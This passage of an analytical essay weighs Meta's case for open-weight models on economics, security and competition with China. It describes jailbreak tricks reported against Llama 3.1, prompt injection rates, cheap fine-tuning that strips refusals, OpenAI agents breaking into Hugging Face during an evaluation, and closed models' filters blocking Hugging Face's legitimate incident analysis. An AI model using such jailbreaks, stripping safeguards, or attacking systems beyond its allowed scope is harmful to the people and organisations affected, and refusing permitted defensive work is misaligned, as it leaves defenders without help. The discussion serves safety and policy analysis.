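The last step is the least certain. OpenRouter handled less than 1% of the market, and its customers had chosen a service that makes switching easy. Nagle and Yue argue that other customers probably switch even less, so their estimate may be too low. But they count a model as better whenever it scores higher on one test and costs less. A company may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, legal guarantees, or months of work adapting its software to one model. Companies spend some of the $24.8 billion for these reasons, so that part would not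 be a saving.

Nagle and Yue also estimated what users of open models would have paid if those models hadn't existed and they had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. This estimate is a better guide to who had already benefited, and it was much smaller, between $350 million and $1.23 billion for the whole market in 2025. It leaves out people who run models on their own machines, the value of fine-tuning, and any effect of open models on the price of closed ones. It is low partly because closed developers also sell cheap small models, and users could often have switched to one of those.

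Even that sum is only partly due to Llama. The open models that beat closed ones on both price and test scores were mainly Chinese, along with one from OpenAI. Nagle and Yue's list of the main ones includes no Llama models.

Nagle, who is affiliated with both MIT and the Linux Foundation, presented the findings on the foundation's website in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025). The foundation supports open source software and had published research on the economics of open source AI earlier that year. Meta commissioned that research, as the foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025) discloses, so it is a poor independent check on Meta's claims. Nagle and Yue's paper deserves more weight because it explains its method in detail and because one of its main results, that people were making little use of open models, is hard to reconcile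 with the claim that these models had already transformed the economy.

That result may no longer hold. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that open-weight models handled 69.1% of the tokens that could be attributed to either open or closed models in a 2026 snapshot of OpenRouter. He warns that OpenRouter isn't the whole AI economy, and a snapshot can catch an unusual moment. Open models' share of spending probably rose less than their share of tokens. If the average prices of 2025 still applied, 69% of the tokens would bring in about 22% of the revenue. That would still be a big change from 4%, and it suggests that some of the obstacles Nagle and Yue couldn't identify were temporary.

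Lower prices spread the value of AI, but they aren't quite profit sharing as Seger and colleagues describe it, which includes taxes, payments to people whose work trained the models, and a "windfall clause", under which a company would promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output. Meta released Llama without any such arrangement. The people who wrote its training text got no share, and some authors sued Meta over copyright. Interconnects predicts that open models will eventually create more value than closed ones, with the revenue spread across many firms. If so, most of that revenue will go to companies that can build a product around a free model.

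### Who made the decisions

Meta has experimented with shared control through its Community Forums, in which a representative group of people hears from experts, discusses a difficult question and makes recommendations. According to Seger and colleagues, Meta tested the method in several countries before expanding it to a nearly global scale. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) call the forums and a similar project at Anthropic initial steps in a promising direction.

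Meta alone decided which Llama models to publish, who could use them and when to end the series. The people who had built 85,000 variants of the models had no say when Meta made its next flagship model closed.

When a company publishes a model's weights, it makes that decision for everyone, including people who would have preferred it to wait. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, defended open release by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues share his worry but observe that he wasn't saying who should make such a high-stakes choice. They suggest that speakers who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead of invoking democracy.

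### Computers, data and distribution

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a broader objection in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accept that open releases can make AI easier to examine, reuse and extend, but argue that openness alone does little about the concentration of power. Besides a model, a company needs enormous computing power, data, the labour to prepare that data, and a way to reach customers. A handful of companies own most of these. When one of them gives away a model, the people who build on it often have to rent computers from that company or a similar one, and the company can adopt their best ideas in its own products.

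The part about computing power has good evidence behind it. NTIA noted in 2024 that Meta expected to have 350,000 H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds. Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. A university with 500 would need about 32 times as long to repeat that training, even if it used its chips just as efficiently and for nothing else. NTIA thought limits like these made open weights unlikely to have much effect on the market for the most advanced models.

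Distribution also seems to favor large companies. People can download Muse Spark Open from Hugging Face, but the other places Meta lists are the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A startup that uses one of these services avoids depending on Meta but becomes a customer of another large technology company. None of the 85,000 variants of Llama came with an audience like the one Meta AI had in WhatsApp and Instagram.

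The best reply to Widder, Whittaker and West is that a cheap alternative limits what powerful companies can charge, even if those companies own most of the computers. Any hosting company can serve an open model, so the price tends to fall towards the cost of running it. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five sources, including Amazon and Google, offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

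The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the examples. Among open models, the correlation between the number of hosts and log price was only −0.23, so the number of hosts accounts for about 5% of the variation. The large average gap between open and closed prices is stronger evidence, though open models may also be cheaper because they are often smaller.

It's harder to show that open models have made closed ones cheaper. Nagle and Yue think this is likely, but prices within each family of models hardly moved during the months they studied. Most customers stayed with closed models even when a better and cheaper open one was available, and a seller has little reason to cut prices for customers who don't leave. Sellers should have more reason to cut them now if open models' share of use has risen as much as Tunguz's figure suggests.

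Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different kinds of power. Competition among hosts protects customers from being overcharged for an existing model, but it doesn't give anyone outside the big laboratories the means to train the next one, and the protection weakens if new open models stop coming. The US Federal Trade Commission has said that open models can help competition but has also warned companies against using temporary openness to build lasting power, Tech Policy Press reported. When Meta made its flagship model closed in April 2026, customers who wanted a cheap, up-to-date open model could turn to other developers. They would have been in a much weaker position if Meta had been the only company publishing good open models.

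## Whether publishing weights makes AI more secure

Zuckerberg argued in 2026, much as he had in 2024, that openness made software more secure and will do the same for AI. In his August 2026 essay on Meta's website, he added that users of open systems can "easily upgrade" to the safest version. The argument could mean that outsiders will make an open model itself safer, or that defenders who have open models will make everything else safer. The history of software is mainly evidence about whether outsiders improve what they can inspect.

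### Fixing code and fixing weights

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), which reports Meta's security tests for Llama 3.1, includes a short program with a deliberate flaw. The program reserves 32 bytes of memory for text, then copies in whatever the user supplies without checking its length. Text longer than 32 bytes spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses the extra characters carefully can change data stored there.

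A programmer who reads the code can point to the line that does the copying. Programmers also find such mistakes by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge amounts of random input until it crashes. Whoever finds the flaw tells the program's maintainers, who add a length check, confirm that the attack no longer works and publish a new version that protects everyone who installs it.

Models have flaws too, but these can't be traced to a faulty line of code. According to Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), testers could get harmful answers by adding the word "hypothetically", giving the model a character to play, or working up to a request gradually. These behaviours come from the same billions of weights that produce everything else the model does. Meta used its testers' findings to improve its training examples. More training makes a known trick less likely to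 work, but it doesn't guarantee that a different wording will fail. The testers also found weaker safeguards in languages for which Meta had little safety data.

Old versions of software also stay in use, sometimes for decades, but their owners have a reason to upgrade. As Mowshowitz argued, a model's safeguards mostly protect other people, so someone who wants help with a crime will keep the version that provides it.

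The comparison with software works much better when the user is the potential victim. In a prompt injection attack, for example, somebody hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it will follow them. Such attacks succeeded against the largest Llama 3.1 model about 22% of the time. A company whose product is vulnerable wants a fix as much as any Linux user does. Meta published a filter called Prompt Guard, which anyone can use or try to improve. In one test, it caught 71% of hidden instructions, with false alarms on 1% of harmless text.

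### Research that needs the weights

Outsiders can also use published weights to learn how to make models safer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that several kinds of research on security, safety and the inner workings of models require published weights. For example, researchers can't measure a closed model's internal calculations. Safety filters can also obstruct research. One group needed a model without filters to simulate how people behave online, including how they abuse each other.

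Weights aren't always enough, though, because some questions concern the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied how removing dangerous material from the training data changes a model, so they had to train their own models from scratch. They used a Llama model to draw up lists of keywords to search for, but they could not have done the experiment by downloading Llama and studying it.

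### What marginal risk measures

Whether these benefits justify a release depends on how much danger it adds. Kapoor and colleagues, who included Joelle Pineau of Meta, propose answering six questions about each type of misuse:

1. What is the threat, and who would carry it out?
2. How large is the risk without open models?
3. What defences already exist?
4. What evidence is there that open models add to the risk?
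5. How easily could defenders deal with the addition?
6. What does the analysis assume, and how uncertain is it?

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to fake sexual images of real people and concluded that open models added considerable risk and had already caused harm. Such images existed long before AI, but making one with Photoshop takes some skill. Once somebody has fine-tuned an open image generator to depict a particular person, almost anyone can use it, and some of these generators run on a phone. Developers of closed generators can block such requests, but users can remove the block from an open one.

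In early 2024, they judged that open models added little risk from automated tools that find flaws in software, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI to improve their own. This conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six didn't fully address the framework's questions. They added that the studies weren't necessarily wrong, but didn't show on their own that open models increase risk. These gaps don't show that open models are safe, either. The framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

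### Meta's tests of Llama 3.1

Meta's tests addressed the fourth question by comparing people who had Llama 3.1 and the internet with people who had only the internet.

For the hacking test, Meta recruited 62 of its employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated break-in without a language model, then an hour on a different break-in of similar difficulty using the largest Llama 3.1 model. Wan and colleagues recorded how many phases each person completed, from surveying the network to gaining greater control over the machine.

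With the model's help, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about nine minutes less on each, while experts completed 6% fewer. Results varied so much from person to person that neither change in the number of phases was statistically significant. No novice finished a whole challenge.

The test is good evidence against a large effect, but Wan and colleagues acknowledged that it could not detect smaller ones. A 22% improvement among novices might be due to the model, but it might also come from practice, because everyone did the challenge without the model first.

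Meta also tested whether Llama 3.1 could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. The model could find the services running on a network, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Wan and colleagues noted that a skilled attacker might have done better by fine-tuning it or giving it better tools.

In the test for chemical and biological weapons, teams of two had six hours to plan a fictitious attack. Some teams had no scientific training and others had a moderate amount. The control teams had the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3.1 with web search, software for calculations and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Experts then scored the plans on accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the chance of success. The scores did not differ significantly between teams with Llama 3.1 and teams without it.

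The test was reasonably demanding because the model had tools and a library. Meta's account mentions a statistical check that the sample was large enough, but doesn't give the number of teams. The test also measured how well people could plan an attack, not whether they could make the weapon.

### What later models changed

These results were good evidence for releasing Llama 3.1, but they don't cover its successors. By mid-2025 the developers of closed models had become much less confident. O'Brien and colleagues recount that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Neither statement proves that a model had made an attack easier, but developers could no longer rule out that risk for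 newer models by citing a study of Llama 3.1.

AI's improvement at hacking is more obvious. Llama 3.1 failed every time it tried to exploit a weakness in a simulated network. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

### Removing safeguards

The tests of Llama 3.1 would have mattered less if developers could make a dangerous model reliably refuse harmful requests. But people can cheaply train away a published model's refusals, as Jeffrey Ladish's team found with Llama 3. O'Brien and colleagues note that even methods designed to resist tampering usually fail within a few hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights.

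People can also remove safeguards by accident. In one experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the strongest existing protections. One explanation is that safety training adds a thin layer over a model's abilities and leaves them intact.

This suggests keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning, which is what O'Brien and colleagues tried to do:

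1. They had Llama 3.3 read 24,453 documents on biology related to weapons and list the important terms.
2. They searched their training data for documents that contained at least two of these terms.
3. In the stricter version, they removed all the documents they found, about 8% of those used in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the documents for the final phase, and they put back the ones it judged harmless.
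4. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some on the filtered data and some on all of it.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics but did as well as unfiltered models on general knowledge. On the harder version of the biology test, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

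The researchers then tried to train the filtered models on the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods could. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. If each chip rented for $3 an hour, the attack would cost about $100, so the cost of computing power wouldn't stop an attacker from training for longer.

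O'Brien and colleagues think a dangerous collection of text would be harder to assemble than the scientific documents, which were fairly harmless and came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. But they admit that nobody knows how good the dangerous collection would have to be.

A filtered model can still use the answer if somebody gives it a paper that contains it. Adding another safeguard made the models worse at this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. The models tested were also small and less capable than other open models of their size, so filtering may work differently on a model like Muse Spark Open.

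O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as a willingness to write abuse. If so, filtering may do more to prevent misuse in biology than in hacking. A model that is good at programming has already learned much of what it takes to find software flaws, and no developer would remove programming from the training data.

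### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran the kind of test Mowshowitz had wanted from Meta, on a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, then used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as dangerous as they could.

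Researchers first rewarded a model for answering harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 practice challenges.

OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged unable to give novices significant help with known biological threats. In OpenAI's biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was slightly better than o3 on one test and worse on the rest. It was generally better than other open models, though often only slightly. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in procedures. Extra training hardly improved its hacking. Without hints, it failed on all five simulated networks, as o3 did.

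OpenAI's safety group also concluded in a review that even the altered model fell short of the company's "High" level of danger, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general abilities trained without this reduction. O'Brien and colleagues removed every document their stricter filter caught, so a partial reduction may not be enough.

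This was a much tougher test than Meta's, because it measured what an attacker could turn the model into. But Wallace and colleagues had relatively little training data and used simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. They didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also published only an outline of their methods, to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't repeat the work exactly.

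They warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases add up. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace.

### Meta's claims about Muse Spark Open

When Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it made similar assurances with less explanation. In its announcement, Meta claimed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model had met its thresholds for release. It put detailed results in the model card, the document that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report soon. The announcement doesn't name any outside evaluator or mention tests of copies with the safeguards removed.

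The US government was unlikely to provide its own assessment. The Trump administration had told developers in August that it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models, according to anonymous sources cited in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

Outsiders can now check Meta's claims more thoroughly than a closed developer's, because they can fine-tune Muse Spark Open themselves and see how long its safeguards last. But few groups can afford to fine-tune a model with 816 billion weights, and by the time they find any serious problem, the weights are already public.

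### What a lead gives defenders

The lag of open models behind closed ones, which Scott Alexander found reassuring, could give defenders a head start in finding and fixing flaws. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to be six to twelve months behind, citing studies from 2024. In 2026, Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was probably six months behind. These estimates use different methods, so they don't prove that the gap has narrowed. The lag in hacking ability may also differ from the lag in general ability.

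A few months can make a big difference. Suppose a defender finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers, the maintainers publish a fix immediately, and each month half of the owners who haven't installed it do so. After four months, 62,500 computers are still vulnerable. That falls to about 15,600 after six months and 244 after a year. In reality, some owners never install anything, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.

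Defenders get this head start only if the closed developer lets them use its model for security work and attackers don't have the model. Neither condition was met for Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and keys, but that there was no evidence of changes to the public models. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI called the other "even more capable", according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026).

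Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, The Stack reported. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers. They used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,600 events, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The records included stolen credentials, which the staff avoided sending to another company by using a local model.

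Zuckerberg's essay cited the case as an example of companies using open models "to patch vulnerabilities". This is a bit generous, since Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes staff using GLM-5.2 to analyse the attackers' software, which isn't the same as having it write the repairs. Zuckerberg also left out that the attacker came from a closed laboratory, which helps his argument in one respect because it shows that keeping weights secret doesn't prevent a model from doing harm.

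The case is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse their requests and that they can run privately. A company in the middle of an attack has little time to ask for special permission. Sending Hugging Face's records to OpenAI would also have given them to the company whose models had attacked it, though Hugging Face didn't know that yet.

Willison (2026) considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes it harder to secure software. It contradicts Kapoor and colleagues' assumption that defenders would have better access to the best tools, on which they based their low estimate of the risk in 2024.

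Publishing weights is one way to correct the imbalance. Closed developers could also relax their filters for defenders whose identity they have checked, and Hugging Face has since joined an OpenAI programme that does this. In a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, similarly saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. He was defending open models, but American companies could follow that advice without publishing weights. A local model would still be better for keeping the records private.

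One incident can't show whether open weights prevent more attacks than they help to cause. GLM-5.2 was useful because it did what Hugging Face asked, and it might do the same for an attacker. Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because it is an AI company with the staff and hardware to run a large model at short notice. A hospital under the same attack could have downloaded GLM-5.2 just as easily, but would probably have needed someone else to run it.

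## Whether American open models counter China

Hugging Face analysed July's attack with a Chinese model because the closed American ones wouldn't help. Meta wants an American open model to fill that role, and argues that publishing models helps the United States compete with China. Its argument combines three claims:

- China will get the abilities of the best American models even if companies keep them closed.
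- Some open model will become the world's standard, and it should be an American one.
- Openness speeds up American developers more than Chinese ones.

Even if Chinese spies could steal every closed model, it wouldn't follow that the world will build on Llama or Muse, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Theft and distillation

When Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that China would steal closed models, he gave no example of China stealing a model's weights. The leak of Meta's first Llama model is weak evidence about how well a company can guard its weights, because Meta had sent Llama's weights to outside researchers.

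Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, provides better evidence for Zuckerberg's claim. In late 2024, Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* noted that Alibaba's Qwen repeatedly identified itself to users as Claude, Anthropic's closed model. That could mean Qwen was trained on Claude's answers, though the name might also have come from text on the web.

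Anthropic made a much more specific accusation on 23 February 2026, when it said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
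| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, vision and the use of tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers went through resellers, who spread the requests across many accounts and replaced each account Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student model a method to copy as well as a result. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

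Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. But outsiders can't check its conclusions because it didn't publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude.

It also didn't measure how much the Chinese models improved. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. But a small amount of well-chosen data can improve a model considerably, so the number of exchanges isn't enough to tell how much these models gained.

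If the accusation is right, secrecy didn't keep all of Claude's abilities from Chinese developers. But distilling a model is a poor substitute for downloading its weights. Distillation takes time, money and chips, the owner of the teacher model can interrupt it, and it produces a new model that may be worse than the original. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out about five months after the accusation, and Zvi Mowshowitz still thought it was probably six months behind the best closed models. By Zuckerberg's own standard, a lag that long matters a great deal, though some of it may be due to a shortage of chips rather than the secrecy of American weights.

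### Whether developers should be free to distil

The Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied for government help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg defended distillation in his August essay on Meta's website. He argues that all AI models derive from human knowledge, that open source developers make progress by letting models learn from one another, and that people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". He says Americans won't be able to lead in open source if they restrict themselves.

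Zuckerberg's point about human knowledge is awkward for companies that trained their own models on other people's writing without asking. But it doesn't answer Anthropic's complaint, which is about competitors who get access through fraud. Anthropic calls distillation itself a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. Even if people may learn from any book, they can't steal a copy. Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long-running debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins, and Zuckerberg doesn't say where he would draw that line.

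His argument about competition is stronger. An American developer that respects Anthropic's terms can't train a competing model on Claude's answers, while Chinese developers allegedly do it anyway. This puts American open-model developers who follow the terms at a disadvantage. The government could reduce that disadvantage by stopping the Chinese developers or by letting American ones do the same. The second option would probably help Meta, but it would give companies less reason to pay for training a frontier model that competitors could immediately learn from.

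Anthropic also warns that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, and that the danger grows if somebody publishes their weights. A distilled model can learn to refuse requests if its training examples include the original model's refusals, but whoever collects the examples can leave those out.

Meta hasn't always defended the freedom to distil. Llama 2's licence banned people from using the model's answers to train other developers' language models. Muse Glimmer does little to support Meta's case, because Meta distilled it from its own Muse Spark 1.2, as Financial Express reported, and nobody in this dispute objects to a company distilling its own model.

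### The contest to become the standard

In November 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, predicted in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that the world would settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android. He wrote that this would happen with or without the United States, and that the standard would become embedded in industry, finance and online trade. Zuckerberg made the same prediction to investors in January 2025 and said that the standard should be American. Days earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's.

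Clegg and Zuckerberg were right that open models would matter, but Chinese developers have benefited most so far. Just Security reported in 2024 that some Chinese models ranked in the top ten on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen gained ground in Hugging Face downloads in 2025, while Meta was outside the top ten for new models. By August 2026, Business Standard reported that Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash rivalled the best American systems.

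When Meta released Muse Spark Open that October, it claimed that the model rivalled and sometimes outperformed the leading Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times. But Muse Spark Open scored 39 on the version of Artificial Analysis' index of general ability that Meta used for comparison, while Xiaomi's leading open model scored 46. Muse Spark Open could still have outperformed Chinese models on particular tests. Meta also claimed that it was the most capable American open-weight model, which could be true even if a Chinese model was better.

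Zuckerberg blames part of the gap on American policy, writing that developers in the United States must comply with many restrictions on training data that foreign developers don't face. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also work under American law, and they make the strongest closed models in the world. The rules may well slow all American developers, but they can't easily explain why only the open models trail. A simpler explanation is that the companies with the best American models don't publish them. Publishing weights might carry extra legal risk, since anyone can then test whether a model has memorised their book, but Zuckerberg doesn't make that argument.

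It is also unclear how much the United States would gain from owning the standard. People keep using an operating system partly because their programs are written for it, and rewriting them is expensive. Switching language models is often much easier, because a hosting company can offer a dozen of them through the same interface. A developer who builds on Llama can switch to Qwen a year later, so an early lead may not last. Some customers will still be slow to switch, particularly if they have fine-tuned a model or tested it carefully for a sensitive job.

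Clegg's best argument is about values. If Anthropic is right about DeepSeek's prompts, DeepSeek used Claude to produce harmless-sounding answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects. People who rely on those models might never notice what was missing. Developers abroad can fine-tune a Chinese model to answer more freely, but only if they know there is a problem and care enough to fix it. Just Security adds that many countries can develop AI only by building on somebody else's open model, because training their own costs so much. A good American open model would give them an alternative to Chinese ones.

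### Whether Meta's closed period helped China

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and did not release an open successor until Muse Glimmer, sixteen months later, which left a gap for others to fill. But most of the Chinese lead came before Meta closed its flagship in April 2026, since Qwen and DeepSeek were already gaining in 2025. Business Standard reported that Llama 4's poor reception forced Meta to change its strategy.

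Meta probably prolonged the Chinese lead by keeping Muse Spark closed. Independent tests in April 2026 showed the model closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. If Meta had published the weights then, it might have had the best open model until Kimi K3 appeared in July. By the time it published a large Muse model, several Chinese developers had better ones available. The damage to America's position is hard to measure, because developers would probably have moved to Kimi K3 that summer anyway.

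### Documented Chinese uses of Llama

Whether openness helps Americans more than Chinese developers depends partly on what those developers gain from American models. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), published by Reuters on 1 November 2024, described the most widely discussed case. Six researchers, some of them from institutes under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned a Llama model with 13 billion weights on 100,000 records of military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and answer questions that arise in operational decisions. The researchers hoped to use it later for strategic planning and simulation training.

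The researchers' own paper, published that June, is good evidence that they built ChatBIT, but there is much less evidence that it was useful. They claimed that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether anyone had put the model into service. Reuters couldn't confirm its capabilities.

Accounts also differ on which Llama they used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but give Llama 1's release date. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2, while Just Security names Llama 1. If they used Llama 1, the leaked copies would have been the easiest way to get it, because Meta had offered it only to approved researchers.

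Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed 100,000 records as a drop in the ocean beside the trillions of tokens that most models learn from. That comparison is misleading because Meta had already trained Llama on an enormous amount of text, so the Chinese researchers only had to add military material. Avoiding the expense of that initial training is the main reason to start from somebody else's weights. Her doubts about what ChatBIT could do were reasonable, but the small dataset doesn't show that Llama contributed little.

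Two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state company that the United States says has ties to the Chinese army, also wrote about using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming from aircraft. Another paper described using Llama to process data for the police. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and its director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, called any use by the Chinese army "unauthorized". But as Pomfret and Pang noted, Meta has few ways to enforce its terms once a model is public.

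DeepSeek used Llama differently. In January 2025 it trained some existing Llama models on answers written by its own model, R1, and published them alongside R1. This is evidence that DeepSeek improved Llama, not that it derived R1 from Llama. Americans could use the improved versions too, and Amazon published a guide to running them on its cloud service. DeepSeek still benefited, because it could show R1's abilities in smaller models without training those models from scratch.

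### Sarah Wynn-Williams's allegations

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 9 April 2025 that the company had begun briefing Chinese officials on AI and other technologies in 2015. She said the explicit goal was to help China outcompete American firms, because the company wanted access to the Chinese market. She drew "a straight line" from those briefings to Chinese military models based on Llama. Meta said her claims were false, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Whistleblower Stokes Congressional Fury Over China Ties* (2025).

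She worked at the company from 2011 to 2017, so she could have first-hand knowledge of the briefings, and she offered senators documents about them. But she left more than five years before Meta released the first Llama, and Tech Policy Press's transcript shows that she relied on what others had reported when senators asked about Llama. The briefings' link to ChatBIT is also weak, because its creators needed Llama's weights and some knowledge of fine-tuning, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a briefing in 2015 helped them get either.

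In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), Wynn-Williams later went further, stating that both DeepSeek's model and Alibaba's Qwen 3 were "built on" Llama and "would not be possible" without it. She cites Amazon's guide to the Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on answers from its R1 model. The guide doesn't support her claim about R1 and isn't about Qwen 3. Chinese developers may well have learned from Llama's design, but they could have done so without the weights, because Meta described the design in its papers. Learning from the design also wouldn't mean that they couldn't have built their models without Llama.

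### Llama in the American military

The ChatBIT report led Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, to call again for the ENFORCE Act, which could have kept American developers from releasing open models. Within days, Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies could use Llama. Until then, its ban on military use had restricted contractors that respected the licence, but Chinese military researchers had ignored it. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, saw the decision as part of the political fight over open models.

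Clegg named Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and other companies as partners. Oracle was using Llama to summarise maintenance documents so that technicians could repair aircraft faster. Scale AI was fine-tuning it to help plan operations and identify adversaries' weaknesses. In late 2024 Meta gave the same permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). The ordinary licence for Llama 4, released five months earlier, excluded developers based in the EU.

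Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, explained that armed forces with a model's weights can run it on their own secure computers, fine-tune it on secret data, and put it on devices in the field. These are advantages over a hosted model, though Meta's announcements describe projects without measurements of how well they worked.

Military use doesn't require publishing a model's weights, since Meta could deliver them privately to the Pentagon and its allies. Publication mainly lets contractors experiment without negotiating first and use tools that others have built. It also didn't guarantee a supply of new models. Seven months after Kaplan's announcement, Meta's new flagship was closed. The licence of Muse Spark Open again prohibits military use unless Meta makes another exception.

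### Who gains more from a published model

A published model helps only those who don't already have something as good. Suppose the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones. If Meta publishes a model that is three months behind the American frontier, Chinese developers can use it immediately, which halves the gap between the two countries. American startups also benefit, but the leading American laboratories gain very little because they already have better models. If the published model is seven months behind, Chinese developers don't need it, and neither do most American startups, as long as they are free to download a Chinese one.

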